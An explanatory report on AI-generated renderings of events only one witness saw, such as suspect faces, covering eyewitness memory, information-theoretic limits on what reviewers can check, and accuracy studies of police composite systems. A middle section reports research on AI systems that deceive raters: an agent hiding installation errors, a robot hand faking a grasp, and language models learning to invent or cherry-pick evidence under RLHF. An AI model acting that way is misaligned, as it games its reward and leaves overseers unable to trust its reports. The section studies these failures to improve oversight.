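# Overseeing AI depictions of events that only a witness saw

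## What it means to depict an event that only a witness saw

Police artists have long drawn suspects from witnesses' descriptions. AI models now also turn a witness's account into a face, a scene, a video or a written narrative. This report calls all of these *renderings*, whether a person or a model made them. Police in Goodyear, Arizona, published a photorealistic AI rendering of a face in November 2025, with a notice that it depicted no real person, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). Renderings are hardest to check when only one witness saw the event and no camera recorded it, because nobody can compare the rendering with what it depicts.

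Suppose a street robbery has a single witness. She tells the police that the robber was a man in his forties with a thick moustache, a dark beanie, a heavy build and perhaps a scar on the left cheek. An officer types these details into an image model, which returns a photorealistic face. Such a face also needs an eye colour, a nose, a jaw, earlobes, eyebrows, a skin texture and an expression. The witness mentioned none of these, so the model supplied them.

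A detailed template for describing a face shows how much the robbery witness's account leaves open. *IdentiFace* (2026), a system for generating suspect faces, uses a template with eight headings: basic information, an overview with notable marks, hair, eyes, eyebrows, mouth, nose and ears. The nose heading alone covers height, width and profile. A model could fill in the whole template because it was looking at photographs. The witness would leave the eyes, eyebrows, nose and ears blank. Whatever a rendering shows for those features is *added detail*, meaning anything that her account neither contains nor implies.

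### From the event to the viewer

Several steps separate the robbery from the person who looks at the picture, and each can fail in its own way. The witness perceives something, remembers it and puts it into words. A model or an artist turns the words into a picture, and a viewer draws conclusions from it.

Witnesses do not perceive most of a scene. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and people attend to a small part of what the eye takes in. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a review of eyewitness research by an expert committee in the United States, describes an experiment in which a stranger started a conversation with a pedestrian. Someone carried a door between the two, and behind it a different person, with different clothes and a different voice, took the stranger's place. More than half of the pedestrians did not notice. In a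 robbery, a gun may draw a witness's attention away from the robber's face.

Witnesses then fill the gaps with what they expect to see. When the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a red seven of spades, many reported an ordinary card and defended that report even after a longer look. People also sort faces into types. The witness may have registered only "heavy man with a moustache" and not the shape of his nose, in which case no later interview will recover it.

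Memory changes what a witness perceived. Psychologists say that a person reconstructs an event at each telling, partly from what they stored at the time and partly from general knowledge and things they have learned since. Retelling smooths over inconsistencies. Because people associate guns with robberies, a witness may remember a gun in a robbery that had none. The Council's committee also gives an example relevant to the robbery, in which a witness hears from the police that a suspect has a moustache and later remembers having seen it.

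A witness's words are even less precise than the witness's memory. "Heavy" and "thick" have no fixed scale, and a witness who is never asked about ears probably won't mention them. The *statement* is what the witness said, as the police recorded it before anyone made a rendering. The order matters because a witness who has already seen a picture may describe the picture instead of the event.

The model then has to fill in everything the statement left open. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, and that an image model is likely to fill the gaps using correlations in its training data. The nose in the picture is therefore one that tends to go with words like "heavy", "forties" and "moustache". It may reflect what such men have in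 common, but it provides no information about the man the witness saw. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) describes the same process in tools that "unmask" a covered face by statistically inferring plausible features.

The word "perhaps" is the hardest to depict. A single photographic face either has a scar on the left cheek or does not, so it cannot show that the witness was unsure about the scar. Hutchinson and his co-authors want a picture to be consistent with everything the text allows and with nothing else. They suggest two ways to get closer to this. A system can keep the picture vague by blurring what the text does not mention, drawing a stick figure or turning the figure away from the viewer. Or it can return a set of pictures that covers the possible readings, which for the robber would mean some faces with the scar and some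 without, and a range of noses. Neither suggestion suits a police appeal, which needs one face that somebody might recognise.

In the finished image, the moustache that the witness described and the nose that the model supplied look equally certain, so a viewer cannot tell from the image which detail came from the witness. Sometimes the viewer is the witness herself, and the image may then influence the memory it was based on.

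### Fidelity to the statement and fidelity to the event

A reviewer who has both the statement and the rendering can compare them. How well they match is the rendering's *fidelity to the statement*. How well the rendering matches what happened is its *fidelity to the event*. Measuring that requires *ground truth*, an independent record of the face or the scene, and no such record exists for the robbery.

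A rendering can be faithful to the witness's statement without being faithful to the event, and vice versa. Suppose the robber was clean-shaven, but the witness mistook the edge of his dark scarf for a thick moustache. A picture of a man with a thick moustache would match her statement but get the face's most conspicuous feature wrong. If the model left the moustache out by mistake, a careful reviewer would reject the picture, even though it was closer to the robber's real appearance. Details that the witness never mentioned can't be checked against her statement at all. If she didn't describe the robber's eyes, a picture that makes them brown doesn't contradict her, but it may still be wrong.

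Hutchinson and colleagues draw much the same distinction from linguistics. They treat text, image and world as three things, and note that a description and a depiction may each be consistent with different worlds. Technical work on generated sketches can easily conflate the three. *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion* (2025), for instance, compares three sketch generators, two of which use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to bring the sketch closer to the description. This makes the sketch more faithful to the description, including any errors in it.

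Two groups of people do the comparing. During training, a model's developer may pay raters to score its outputs or pick the better of two, and then adjust the model towards what the raters preferred. Once the model is in use, the reviewers are professionals such as detectives, asylum caseworkers, lawyers and judges. Nobody in either group saw the robbery. A rater who compares two faces, both with the moustache, the beanie, the build and the scar, has to choose on other grounds, such as which one looks more real. The model may learn from that choice what sort of nose raters find convincing, but it cannot learn what sort the robber had.

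This differs from checking a summary against a document, where the reviewer can open the document that the summary has to match. More time or a second reader will improve a sloppy check. Reviewers can also get better at comparing a rendering with a statement in the same way. But the statement is only another account of the event, and a reviewer could study it for a week without learning whether the man had a moustache.

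### Composites, misinformation and lineups

Psychologists were studying this problem decades before image generators existed, because police already used *facial composites*, which are likenesses of unknown people that an artist or a computer system builds from a witness's memory. Older systems assemble a face from separate features. Newer ones show the witness an array of whole faces and generate further arrays from her choices until a likeness emerges. Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020), in *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, distinguish how building a composite affects the witness who builds it from how seeing it affects another witness to the same crime. The distinction also applies to a generated face, which one witness may help to refine and another may see on the news.

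Much of this research grew out of work on the *misinformation effect*. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (Loftus, 2005) defines it as the impairment in memory for the past after exposure to misleading information. In the typical experiment, people watch an event, then receive a false detail about it, and later answer questions about what they saw. The false detail can come in a picture as well as in words. In some of the experiments that Sporer and colleagues review, witnesses saw a composite to which the researchers had added a moustache, and later recalled a moustache.

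A common explanation is a failure of *source monitoring*, which is working out where a remembered detail came from. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes a quick, largely automatic way of doing this and a slower, more deliberate one, which people tend to use when a mistake would have serious consequences. The robbery witness may remember two faces, the robber's and the generated one. The generated face can feel more familiar simply because she saw it more recently and perhaps many times.

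A witness may change her answer even though her memory has not changed, because she has become more or less willing to commit to one. Researchers call this a shift in her *response criterion*. For example, a witness who sees a poor composite might doubt her recollection and decline to pick anyone, although she remembers the face as well as before.

Researchers often measure such changes with a lineup, in which the witness looks at a suspect among *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent of the crime. A *target-present lineup* contains the person the witness saw and a *target-absent lineup* does not, so picking nobody is a mistake in the first and correct in the second. Researchers can only measure how often witnesses choose an innocent suspect when the culprit is somewhere else by using a target-absent lineup.

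Results from lineup tests often take the form of an *odds ratio*. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues that Sporer's review covers, 84% of witnesses who had seen no composite picked the right person from a target-present lineup, against 44% of those who had seen one. The odds of a correct choice are the share who were right divided by the share who were not:

$$\frac{0.84}{0.16} = 5.25 \qquad \frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx 0.79 \qquad \frac{0.79}{5.25} \approx 0.15$$

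The odds ratio is thus about 0.15, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Witnesses who saw a composite were about half as likely to be right (44% against 84%), not 15% as likely, because odds ratios look more dramatic than percentages when success is common. This experiment found one of the largest effects in its field, and others found little or none.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

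This raises two questions. How can someone who did not see an event judge how faithfully a rendering depicts it? And how does seeing the rendering affect the witness's memory and the reviewer's beliefs?

Case files rarely settle either one. A conviction doesn't prove that a composite was a good likeness, since the composite may have led the police to the man, and the witness may have picked him out because he resembled it. Sporer and his co-authors hold that only experiments can establish objectively whether an identification was accurate. Researchers who stage an event know what happened in it. In a *known-face test*, a mock witness describes or builds a face that the researcher has on file, so the researcher can compare the result with the original. Memory experiments also allow this kind of check. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed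 people 24 images and later showed some of them AI-altered versions, so the researchers could tell whether people remembered the original or the edit.

Applying such results to a real robbery requires several assumptions, some of them shaky. One is that a volunteer's memory behaves like a victim's. Researchers are not allowed to terrify volunteers as a robber might, and fear can affect accuracy. The National Research Council cites a study in the London Dungeon, a horror attraction, in which 75% of the less anxious visitors made a correct identification, compared with 18% of the most anxious. The size of an effect may also change with the setting. In one analysis that the Council's committee discusses, the presence of a weapon made a slight difference to accuracy in actual crimes, a slightly larger one in laboratory studies and the largest in simulations. The result for actual crimes is itself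 uncertain, because records of them generally lack ground truth.

Applying findings about one kind of picture to another also requires an assumption. Most of the composite experiments in Sporer's review used older systems that assemble separate features, and the reviewers found none that tested exposure to composites from the newer whole-face systems. A photorealistic face from an image model is even less like the composites tested. It might mislead more because it looks like a photograph, or less if viewers know how it was made.

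An experiment that plants a false moustache in a rendering can measure how the moustache affects memory, but not how many renderings contain one. Known-face tests can help estimate that number. It is harder to find out what share of real lineups contain the culprit, and that share greatly affects how likely a suspect is to be guilty when a witness picks him. Suppose witnesses pick the suspect in 60% of lineups where he is guilty and in 10% of those where he is innocent. If half of all suspects in lineups are guilty, about 86% of the suspects they pick are guilty. If only one in ten is, the figure drops to 40%, even though witnesses pick guilty and innocent suspects at the same rates as before. Turtle, Read and colleagues (2008) asked for more field experiments, and for descriptive research on base rates in particular. Without those rates, an experiment can show that a rendering makes mistakes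 more likely, but not how many innocent people it puts at risk.

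## What a reviewer can and cannot infer without seeing the event

If an image model receives no information about the robbery except the witness's statement, its picture cannot contain more information about the robber than the statement does. This follows from a theorem of information theory. The theorem also limits what raters can teach a model, and what a reviewer can learn by questioning a model or asking more people to look at the picture.

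### The information limit

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an uncertainty, or *entropy*, of one bit, and a question whose answer everyone knows has none. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Let E be the event, S the statement and R the rendering. The model makes R from S, perhaps with some random choices along the way. Once S is fixed, nothing further about the robber can affect R. For any chain of this kind, in which E influences R only through S, the *data processing inequality* holds:

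$$I(E;R) \le I(E;S)$$

Suppose that half of all possible robbers have a moustache, and that the witness is right about it 80% of the time. Her statement then carries about 0.28 bits of information about the moustache, out of a possible 1. A model that always draws what she said preserves all 0.28. If the model gets her words wrong in one picture out of ten, its pictures are right 74% of the time and carry 0.17 bits. A better model can raise that to 0.28 bits at most.

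A model's picture can be accurate even when the model has no information about the case. Suppose that 70% of the men in the city have brown eyes and the witness said nothing about eyes. A model that always draws brown eyes will be right for 70% of robbers, but it would have drawn them whoever the robber was, so the picture carries zero bits about this robber's eyes. At most, a reviewer might learn from it that brown eyes are common in the city. If the model has also learned that heavy men in their forties tend to have a certain kind of nose, the nose it draws does carry a little information about the robber, all of which came from the words "heavy" and "forties".

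The limit changes when the model also receives other traces of the event, such as a photograph of the scene, footage from a doorbell camera or a second witness's statement. With T standing for these traces, the limit becomes I(E;R) ≤ I(E;S,T), which may be much higher. Each trace helps only with what it recorded. A photograph of the street can show the model where to put a doorway, but the model still has to guess the shape of the robber's nose. The officer who types the prompt can also be a source, though a less welcome one. If he already suspects someone and adds that man's square jaw to the description, the jaw in the picture reflects his suspicion.

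The witness may also remember more than she said. If she looks at the picture and says that the nose was wider, she adds information that her first statement lacked, and the limit then applies to the longer statement. But some of her later corrections may come from the picture rather than from her memory.

### How many details are right

The robbery picture contains five details that the witness stated (age, moustache, beanie, build and scar) and seven that the model added (eye colour, nose, jaw, earlobes, eyebrows, skin texture and expression). Assume that each stated detail is right with probability 0.8 and each added one with probability 0.7, which is generous for a nose. The average number of correct details is

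$$5 \times 0.8 + 7 \times 0.7 = 8.9$$

If the details are independent, the probability that all twelve are right is

$$0.8^5 \times 0.7^7 \approx 0.328 \times 0.082 \approx 0.027$$

On average, most details in the picture are correct, but all of them are correct only about 2.7% of the time. Even the five stated details are all correct in only a third of cases. A reviewer who accepts these numbers should expect about three errors but cannot tell from the picture where they are.

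The 2.7%, unlike the average of 8.9, assumes that each detail is right or wrong independently of the others, which is doubtful here. Bad light makes a witness less reliable about everything she saw. The model's guesses also tend to be right or wrong together, because they suit a typical man and the robber may not be one. Suppose half of witnesses had a good view and are right about each detail with probability 0.95, while the other half had a poor view and are right with probability 0.65. Suppose also that the model's guesses are right with probability 0.9 for the half of robbers who are typical and 0.5 for the rest. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.7, but if the view is unrelated to how typical the robber is, the chance that all twelve details are right rises to about 11%, four times the earlier figure. The averages alone are consistent with any chance from 0 to 70%.

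Catching one mistake can also change how much a reviewer should trust the other details. In the example with good and poor views, learning that the beanie was wrong makes a poor view much more likely and lowers the probability that each of the other stated details is correct from 80% to about 69%. If the errors were independent, the mistake about the beanie would not change the probability that the moustache is correct.

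Researchers can test whether errors are independent wherever they have ground truth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this for nine AI judges by counting how many got each item wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one such item. All nine were right on another 290. The same count would work for renderings of known faces. With the probabilities assumed above, independent errors would put most pictures within about a detail and a half of 8.9. A surplus of nearly perfect and very poor pictures would show that the errors are correlated.

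### What ratings teach a model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on raters' choices. A second model, the *reward model*, usually learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the original model to score well with it. When the raters have only the statement and the picture, the reward is a function of S and R and does not depend on the robber's actual face.

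If two image models differ only in the noses they draw, one broad and one narrow, and raters find both equally convincing, the models earn equal scores. One model may be closer to the robber's real nose in this case, and one may be closer on average over many cases, but no number of further ratings will show which. Ratings can still teach a model to include the moustache and leave out a beard that the witness never mentioned.

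Any other preference that raters share also gets into the reward. Suppose two pictures match the statement equally well and raters choose the more vivid one 60% of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a difference in reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for straying far from the original model, and at the optimum the odds of a vivid picture over a plain one change as follows:

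$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{0.41/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of nearly 60. A model that used to draw vivid and plain pictures equally often would now draw vivid ones about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the plain picture. The two noses earn the same reward, so their odds don't change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the same process, in which preference data tilts the reward and the tilted reward changes behaviour, in language models that learn to agree with their users.

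Raters probably have other preferences besides vividness. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they often prefer a confident answer with a small mistake to an accurate answer full of hedges. A picture that blurs the left cheek because the witness was unsure about the scar is also a hedge, and would probably lose to a sharp picture that gets the scar wrong.

Raters would probably choose a sharply drawn cheek instead. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) found a related trade-off in software that restores damaged images, where higher perceptual quality brought more hallucinated detail. That software starts from a picture of the right scene, which an AI depicting an event only a witness saw does not have.

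*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a clean log may conceal a failed installation. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of clean logs, training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

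They compare the true average value of a model's behaviour, J, with its average value as it appears to the rater, J_obs. The rater may overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, and they call the average sizes of these errors E⁺ and E⁻. They then define two failures relative to a reference model:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ is higher than the reference model's, and J_obs is higher too. The model looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
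- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ is lower than the reference model's, and J is lower too. The model corrects the rater's doubts at the expense of the work itself, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that she worked hard last week.

Their central theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, a model that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a model that is best by J but not by J_obs. Moving from the truly best model to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. Because that difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, either E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall.

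This theory assumes that the AI sees everything and the rater sees only part of it. An image model has no more access to the robber than the rater has, so it can't hide what his nose really looked like. The arithmetic still applies if "best" means best among models that see only the statement, because it depends only on a gap between how good the pictures look and how good they are. Photorealistic skin that makes raters overestimate a picture's accuracy would count as deceptive inflation, even though nobody intended to deceive. A large, clear scar might be an example of overjustification, because it shows the rater that the model used the whole statement but overstates a detail the witness was unsure of.

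Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result in terms of the size of raters' errors. A worse model can rank first only if those errors favour it by at least the difference in quality. If one model gets 8.9 details right on average and another 8.4, the second can rank first only if raters overrate it by at least half a detail more than they overrate the first.

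Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for what raters believe. In three of four toy cases, a training method that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour where ordinary RLHF did not. The method needs a full specification of the rater's beliefs, including how likely the rater thinks each possible course of events is after reading a given log, and these beliefs can differ between people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further, starting from a simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and won approval because people thought it had grasped the ball. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can model human beliefs precisely in practice. For renderings, a developer could measure how far photorealism sways raters and subtract that from the reward. This would remove the bias from photorealism,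 but the rendering with the broad nose and the one with the narrow nose would still score the same.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on real evaluators. A language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was correct. After the model was trained with a reward model based on general human preferences, evaluators approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, though its accuracy barely changed. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

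In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code. They found that the reward model had never received the story, and that the language model had received a version cut so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full story to both, and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters have no time to check long documents.

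The critique weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF but makes it more relevant to renderings. A model that draws the robber and a rater who scores the drawing are both like someone who has to discuss a story without having read it. Chandna and colleagues also ran their newer model with the story withheld again. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, but training no longer pushed the reward up and the accuracy down. So the missing source kept the model from learning the right answers in both experiments, while the additional harm from training depended on the details of the setup.

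### Questioning the model

A reviewer might hope to get the truth from the model itself. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras so that everything looks fine, the AI's internal predictions may reflect the tampering even though the footage doesn't. The problem is to train the AI to report such facts honestly. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, restricts the problem to questions whose right answer is unambiguous and "known by the model".

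That condition fails for the robber's nose. An honest image model would report that it has no information about the nose beyond what the statement implies. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a failure in which an AI that should report the information it has might instead use its internal state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations. An image generator does this by design, picking one face out of the many that fit the statement. An honest model could still help with questions about the picture's origin, such as whether the jaw came from the prompt or how often other samples would have had a different jaw.

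Li and colleagues propose a more active check. A monitor reads the full record of what an AI agent did and tries to expose deception, and a verifier rewards the monitor for claims that the record supports and penalises it for false ones. In tests on role-playing, web search and online shopping, this reduced deception more than the methods they compared it with. For the robbery, a monitor could read everything from the statement to the finished picture and catch a model that attributes an invented scar to the witness. It couldn't tell whether the nose was drawn accurately. The method's guarantee requires the verifier's expected score to stay within half a point of the correct one, on a scale where a valid accusation earns one point and a false one loses one. Without information about what the nose looked like, a verifier can do no better than award about zero, which is a full point from the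 correct score whether the accusation is valid or false.

*Debate* sets two AI systems against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol in which one AI makes a series of claims and the other can challenge any of them. The judge settles the challenged claim by consulting an "oracle", which stands for an outside source such as human judgement, search results or a sensor. If the debaters disagree about whether the witness mentioned a scar, the judge can consult the recorded statement, but the judge has no source to consult about the width of the nose.

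Experiments in which debate helped usually had such a source. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the AIs can see a passage of text that the judge cannot. The debaters help by citing evidence from the passage. In the robbery case, neither debater has such a passage to quote.

A debate about the picture could still mislead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. Holland and colleagues add that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to make and how to frame them. For example, two debaters could agree that the picture matches the statement and spend the whole debate on how lifelike it is. The judge might then become more confident that the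 face is accurate, even though neither debater said anything false.

Consistency checks have the same limitation. A reviewer can reject a picture that shows the robber without his mustache, or a written narrative that has him run in two directions at once. But if each of the seven unstated features has three plausible versions, then 3⁷, or 2,187, different faces agree with the statement and contain no contradiction. All of them would pass a consistency check, though at most one is right on all seven features.

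### Why three raters are not three witnesses

If one reviewer can't judge the nose, comparing several reviewers' answers may seem like an improvement. Researchers have proposed ways to reward honest reports when nobody knows the truth. In *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, people earn more when their reports help predict what others report. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks people both to answer and to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

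These methods can work for people who saw the robber separately. Suppose that two witnesses are each right about the moustache 80% of the time, that their errors are independent and that half of all possible robbers have one. If the first witness saw a moustache, the probability that the second reports one rises from 50% to 68%. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a score that measures how much one report improves the prediction of another:

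$$\text{score} = \log \Pr(\text{other report} \mid \text{my report}) - \log \Pr(\text{other report})$$

With base-two logarithms, a witness who reports honestly gains about 0.10 on average if the other witness is honest too, while one who reports the opposite of what she saw loses about 0.30.

The score rewards honesty here because each witness has a *private signal*, her own view of the robber, which is evidence of what the other witness saw. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) describes the standard setting, in which people also share a belief about how such signals arise. Real witnesses might not fit this setting perfectly. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that the incentives can fail when people have graded impressions but must answer yes or no. A witness with only a faint impression of a moustache might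 then score higher by misreporting it.

Raters of the picture have no private information about the robber. They all see the same statement and the same picture, and if they are paid for agreeing, they can agree about whatever is easiest to see. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analysed this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, using the example of students who grade each other's essays. Students can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and formatting, and if they all grade by length, they can agree without the effort of reading. The researchers proved that a broad class of methods that use only the students' reports cannot guarantee that careful, honest grading earns the highest reward.

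Their alternative was to compare some of the grades with a trusted grader's and pay a flat rate for the rest. It gave stronger guarantees than peer prediction and needed fewer trusted grades. A developer could do something similar by mixing known faces into the raters' work. This would reward raters for judging accuracy well on faces where somebody can measure it, but it wouldn't give them information about the robber.

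Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to language models. They took a model with eight billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and recovered most of its lost truthfulness using rewards from a model with only 0.135 billion. But the theory treats each model's answer as a private signal. For questions about the world, a model may have learned something relevant in training, but several image models that read the same witness statement have no other information about this robber. Scoring them on how well they predict one another would favour the nose they all associate with heavy men in their forties. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a large and varied pool can make up for differences in participants' prior beliefs, but it can't make up for the fact that none of these models saw the robber.

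Condorcet's jury theorem says that if jurors are each more likely right than wrong, and their votes are independent given the truth, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a real trial all react to one body of evidence, so their votes are independent only given that evidence. A larger jury then interprets the evidence more reliably, but its chance of being right levels off at the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the first ten jurors acquit a guilty man, the evidence was probably misleading, and the eleventh will probably acquit him too.

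The moustache example shows how large the difference is. The table gives the probability that the robber had a moustache when everyone asked says he did. The calculation again assumes that half of all possible robbers have one and that a witness is right 80% of the time. It also assumes that a rater reading her statement has a 95% chance of correctly identifying what it says about the moustache.

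| Number who agree | Independent witnesses | Raters of one witness's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 94% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80.0% |

Additional raters guard against misreading, with almost no further gain by the third. No rater can correct the witness's own mistakes, such as taking a scarf for a moustache.

AI judges are an obvious way to get more raters cheaply, but they tend to share mistakes even when they have everything they need to answer correctly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation ρ between their errors:

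$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five smaller open models, each run with two styles of prompt, made up a panel of ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this equivalent number describes how much independent information a panel holds and doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

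The same formula applies to the raters in the table. Their errors, measured against the robber's real face, have a correlation of about 0.73 because they all inherit the witness's mistake. Three of them are as informative as 1.2 independent raters, and an unlimited number would be less informative than 1.4. A second person who saw the robber would add far more, as long as nobody has shown her the first witness's picture.

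## How closely police composites match faces that are known

Most older composite systems did badly in tests where researchers had the real face on file. One newer system has done much better, though its own developers ran most of the experiments.

### How a witness builds a face

A sketch artist interviews the witness, then has her look through reference books and pick the feature shapes closest to what she remembers. The artist lightly draws the face shape and the spacing of the features, changes them when the witness asks, and fills in the detail last.

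*Feature systems* such as E-FIT and PRO-fit use a database of photographed features instead. An operator enters the witness's description, and the software assembles a first face to match. That face has a nose even if the witness never described one, just as an image model's would. But the witness then goes through the features with the operator, who swaps, resizes and moves them until she can't improve the likeness. Photofit, an older British kit, worked similarly, with printed pieces that slotted together like a jigsaw.

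All these methods depend on remembering a face piece by piece, but people don't seem to store faces that way. In Iowa State University's *ISU study finds morphing eyewitness composites better at catching criminals*, the psychologist Gary Wells calls the task "totally unnatural". *Holistic systems* such as EvoFIT and EFIT-V therefore ask the witness to recognise whole faces rather than describe parts of them.

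EvoFIT's developers started with photographs of about 70 young men and used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the main ways in which the faces varied. Each component affects the whole face: one might widen it, another might make it look older. The software generates a new face by choosing an amount *w* of each component *c*:

$$\text{face} = \text{average face} + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

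*A forensically valid comparison of facial composite systems* (Frowd, Carson and colleagues, 2005) describes an early EvoFIT session. The robbery witness would first have given an interview and chosen a hairstyle for every face on the screen. She would have picked six or so face shapes that resembled the robber from about 70, done the same with about 70 skin textures, and then chosen the best single face from the combinations. The software mixes the characteristics of her choices to produce a new set of faces, and she chooses again. With each round the faces become more alike and, if all goes well, more like the robber. During the session the operator can widen the face or lighten the eyes at her request. The session ends when she thinks the likeness is as good as she can make it. In 2005 this took two hours and 35 minutes on average, compared with an hour and ten minutes for E-FIT.

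The current procedure leaves the hair until the end (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025, *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals*). Somebody who has seen a stranger once relies heavily on his hair and the outline of his head, whereas people who know him recognise him mainly by his eyes, brows, nose and mouth. The witness therefore chooses among faces that show only this inner area. She then adjusts sliders for qualities such as age, weight and health before adding hair, ears and neck. Marks come from her description. In a 2007 case in Blackpool, the victim remembered a scar and an earring, and the finished composite included both.

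A witness's choices among faces can also add details missing from her statement, such as the shape of a nose, but a reviewer can't tell whether she remembered them or guessed.

### Naming, sorting and rating

The 2005 comparison tested five methods on ten male celebrities. Fifty volunteers each spent a minute studying a photograph of one they didn't recognise. Three to four hours later they had a *cognitive interview*, in which the witness thinks back to when they saw the face, describes it freely and then tries to add detail to each part of the description. Each volunteer then built one composite with an operator who had not seen the photograph, so each method produced one composite of each celebrity.

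Another 130 people, 26 for each method, tried to name the composites and then the photographs. The researchers divided the number of composites each person named correctly by the number of photographs they could name, so that not knowing a footballer didn't lower anyone's score. They also gave all 50 composites to 14 students, who sorted them into piles in front of the ten photographs.

| Method | Named correctly, all faces | Average-looking faces | Distinctive faces | Sorted correctly |
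|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-FIT | 19.0% | 5.0% | 33.1% | about 70–80% |
| PRO-fit | 17.0% | 14.2% | 19.8% | about 70–80% |
| Sketch | 9.2% | 3.1% | 15.4% | about 70–80% |
| Photofit | 6.2% | 4.6% | 7.7% | about 50% |
| EvoFIT | 1.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% | about 50% |

On average, people who knew the man and saw only the composite named him about 10% of the time. This naming rate doesn't measure how accurate the composites were or how many were good likenesses. People can name the man from a composite with the wrong nose if the rest of the face is close enough.

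The methods rank differently on naming and sorting. People named sketches half as often as E-FITs but sorted them about as well, and for average-looking faces they sorted sketches best. EvoFIT composites were almost useless for naming, yet students matched about half of them to the right photograph, compared with the tenth expected by chance. A viewer can sort a composite correctly if it looks more like one of the ten faces on display than the other nine, and the right hairstyle may be enough for that. To name it, the viewer has to think of one person out of everyone they know.

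Researchers also ask people to rate how closely a composite resembles the photograph, which is quick and doesn't require raters who know the person. But detectives making a public appeal need someone to come up with a name, so spontaneous naming is the most relevant of the three measures.

The ranking of systems in this experiment is less certain than the low overall rate. Each method had only one operator, so a difference between E-FIT and sketches could partly reflect a difference between two people. With only ten faces, a single composite could also change the results. A PRO-fit of the footballer Michael Owen, which 46% of people named, accounts for much of that system's success with average-looking faces.

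### EvoFIT after 2005

EvoFIT's developers changed the system substantially after these poor results. *A decade of evolving composite techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) later pooled 23 studies in which 432 people built composites and 637 tried to name them. It reported that EvoFIT composites were over four times as identifiable as those from feature systems and sketch artists.

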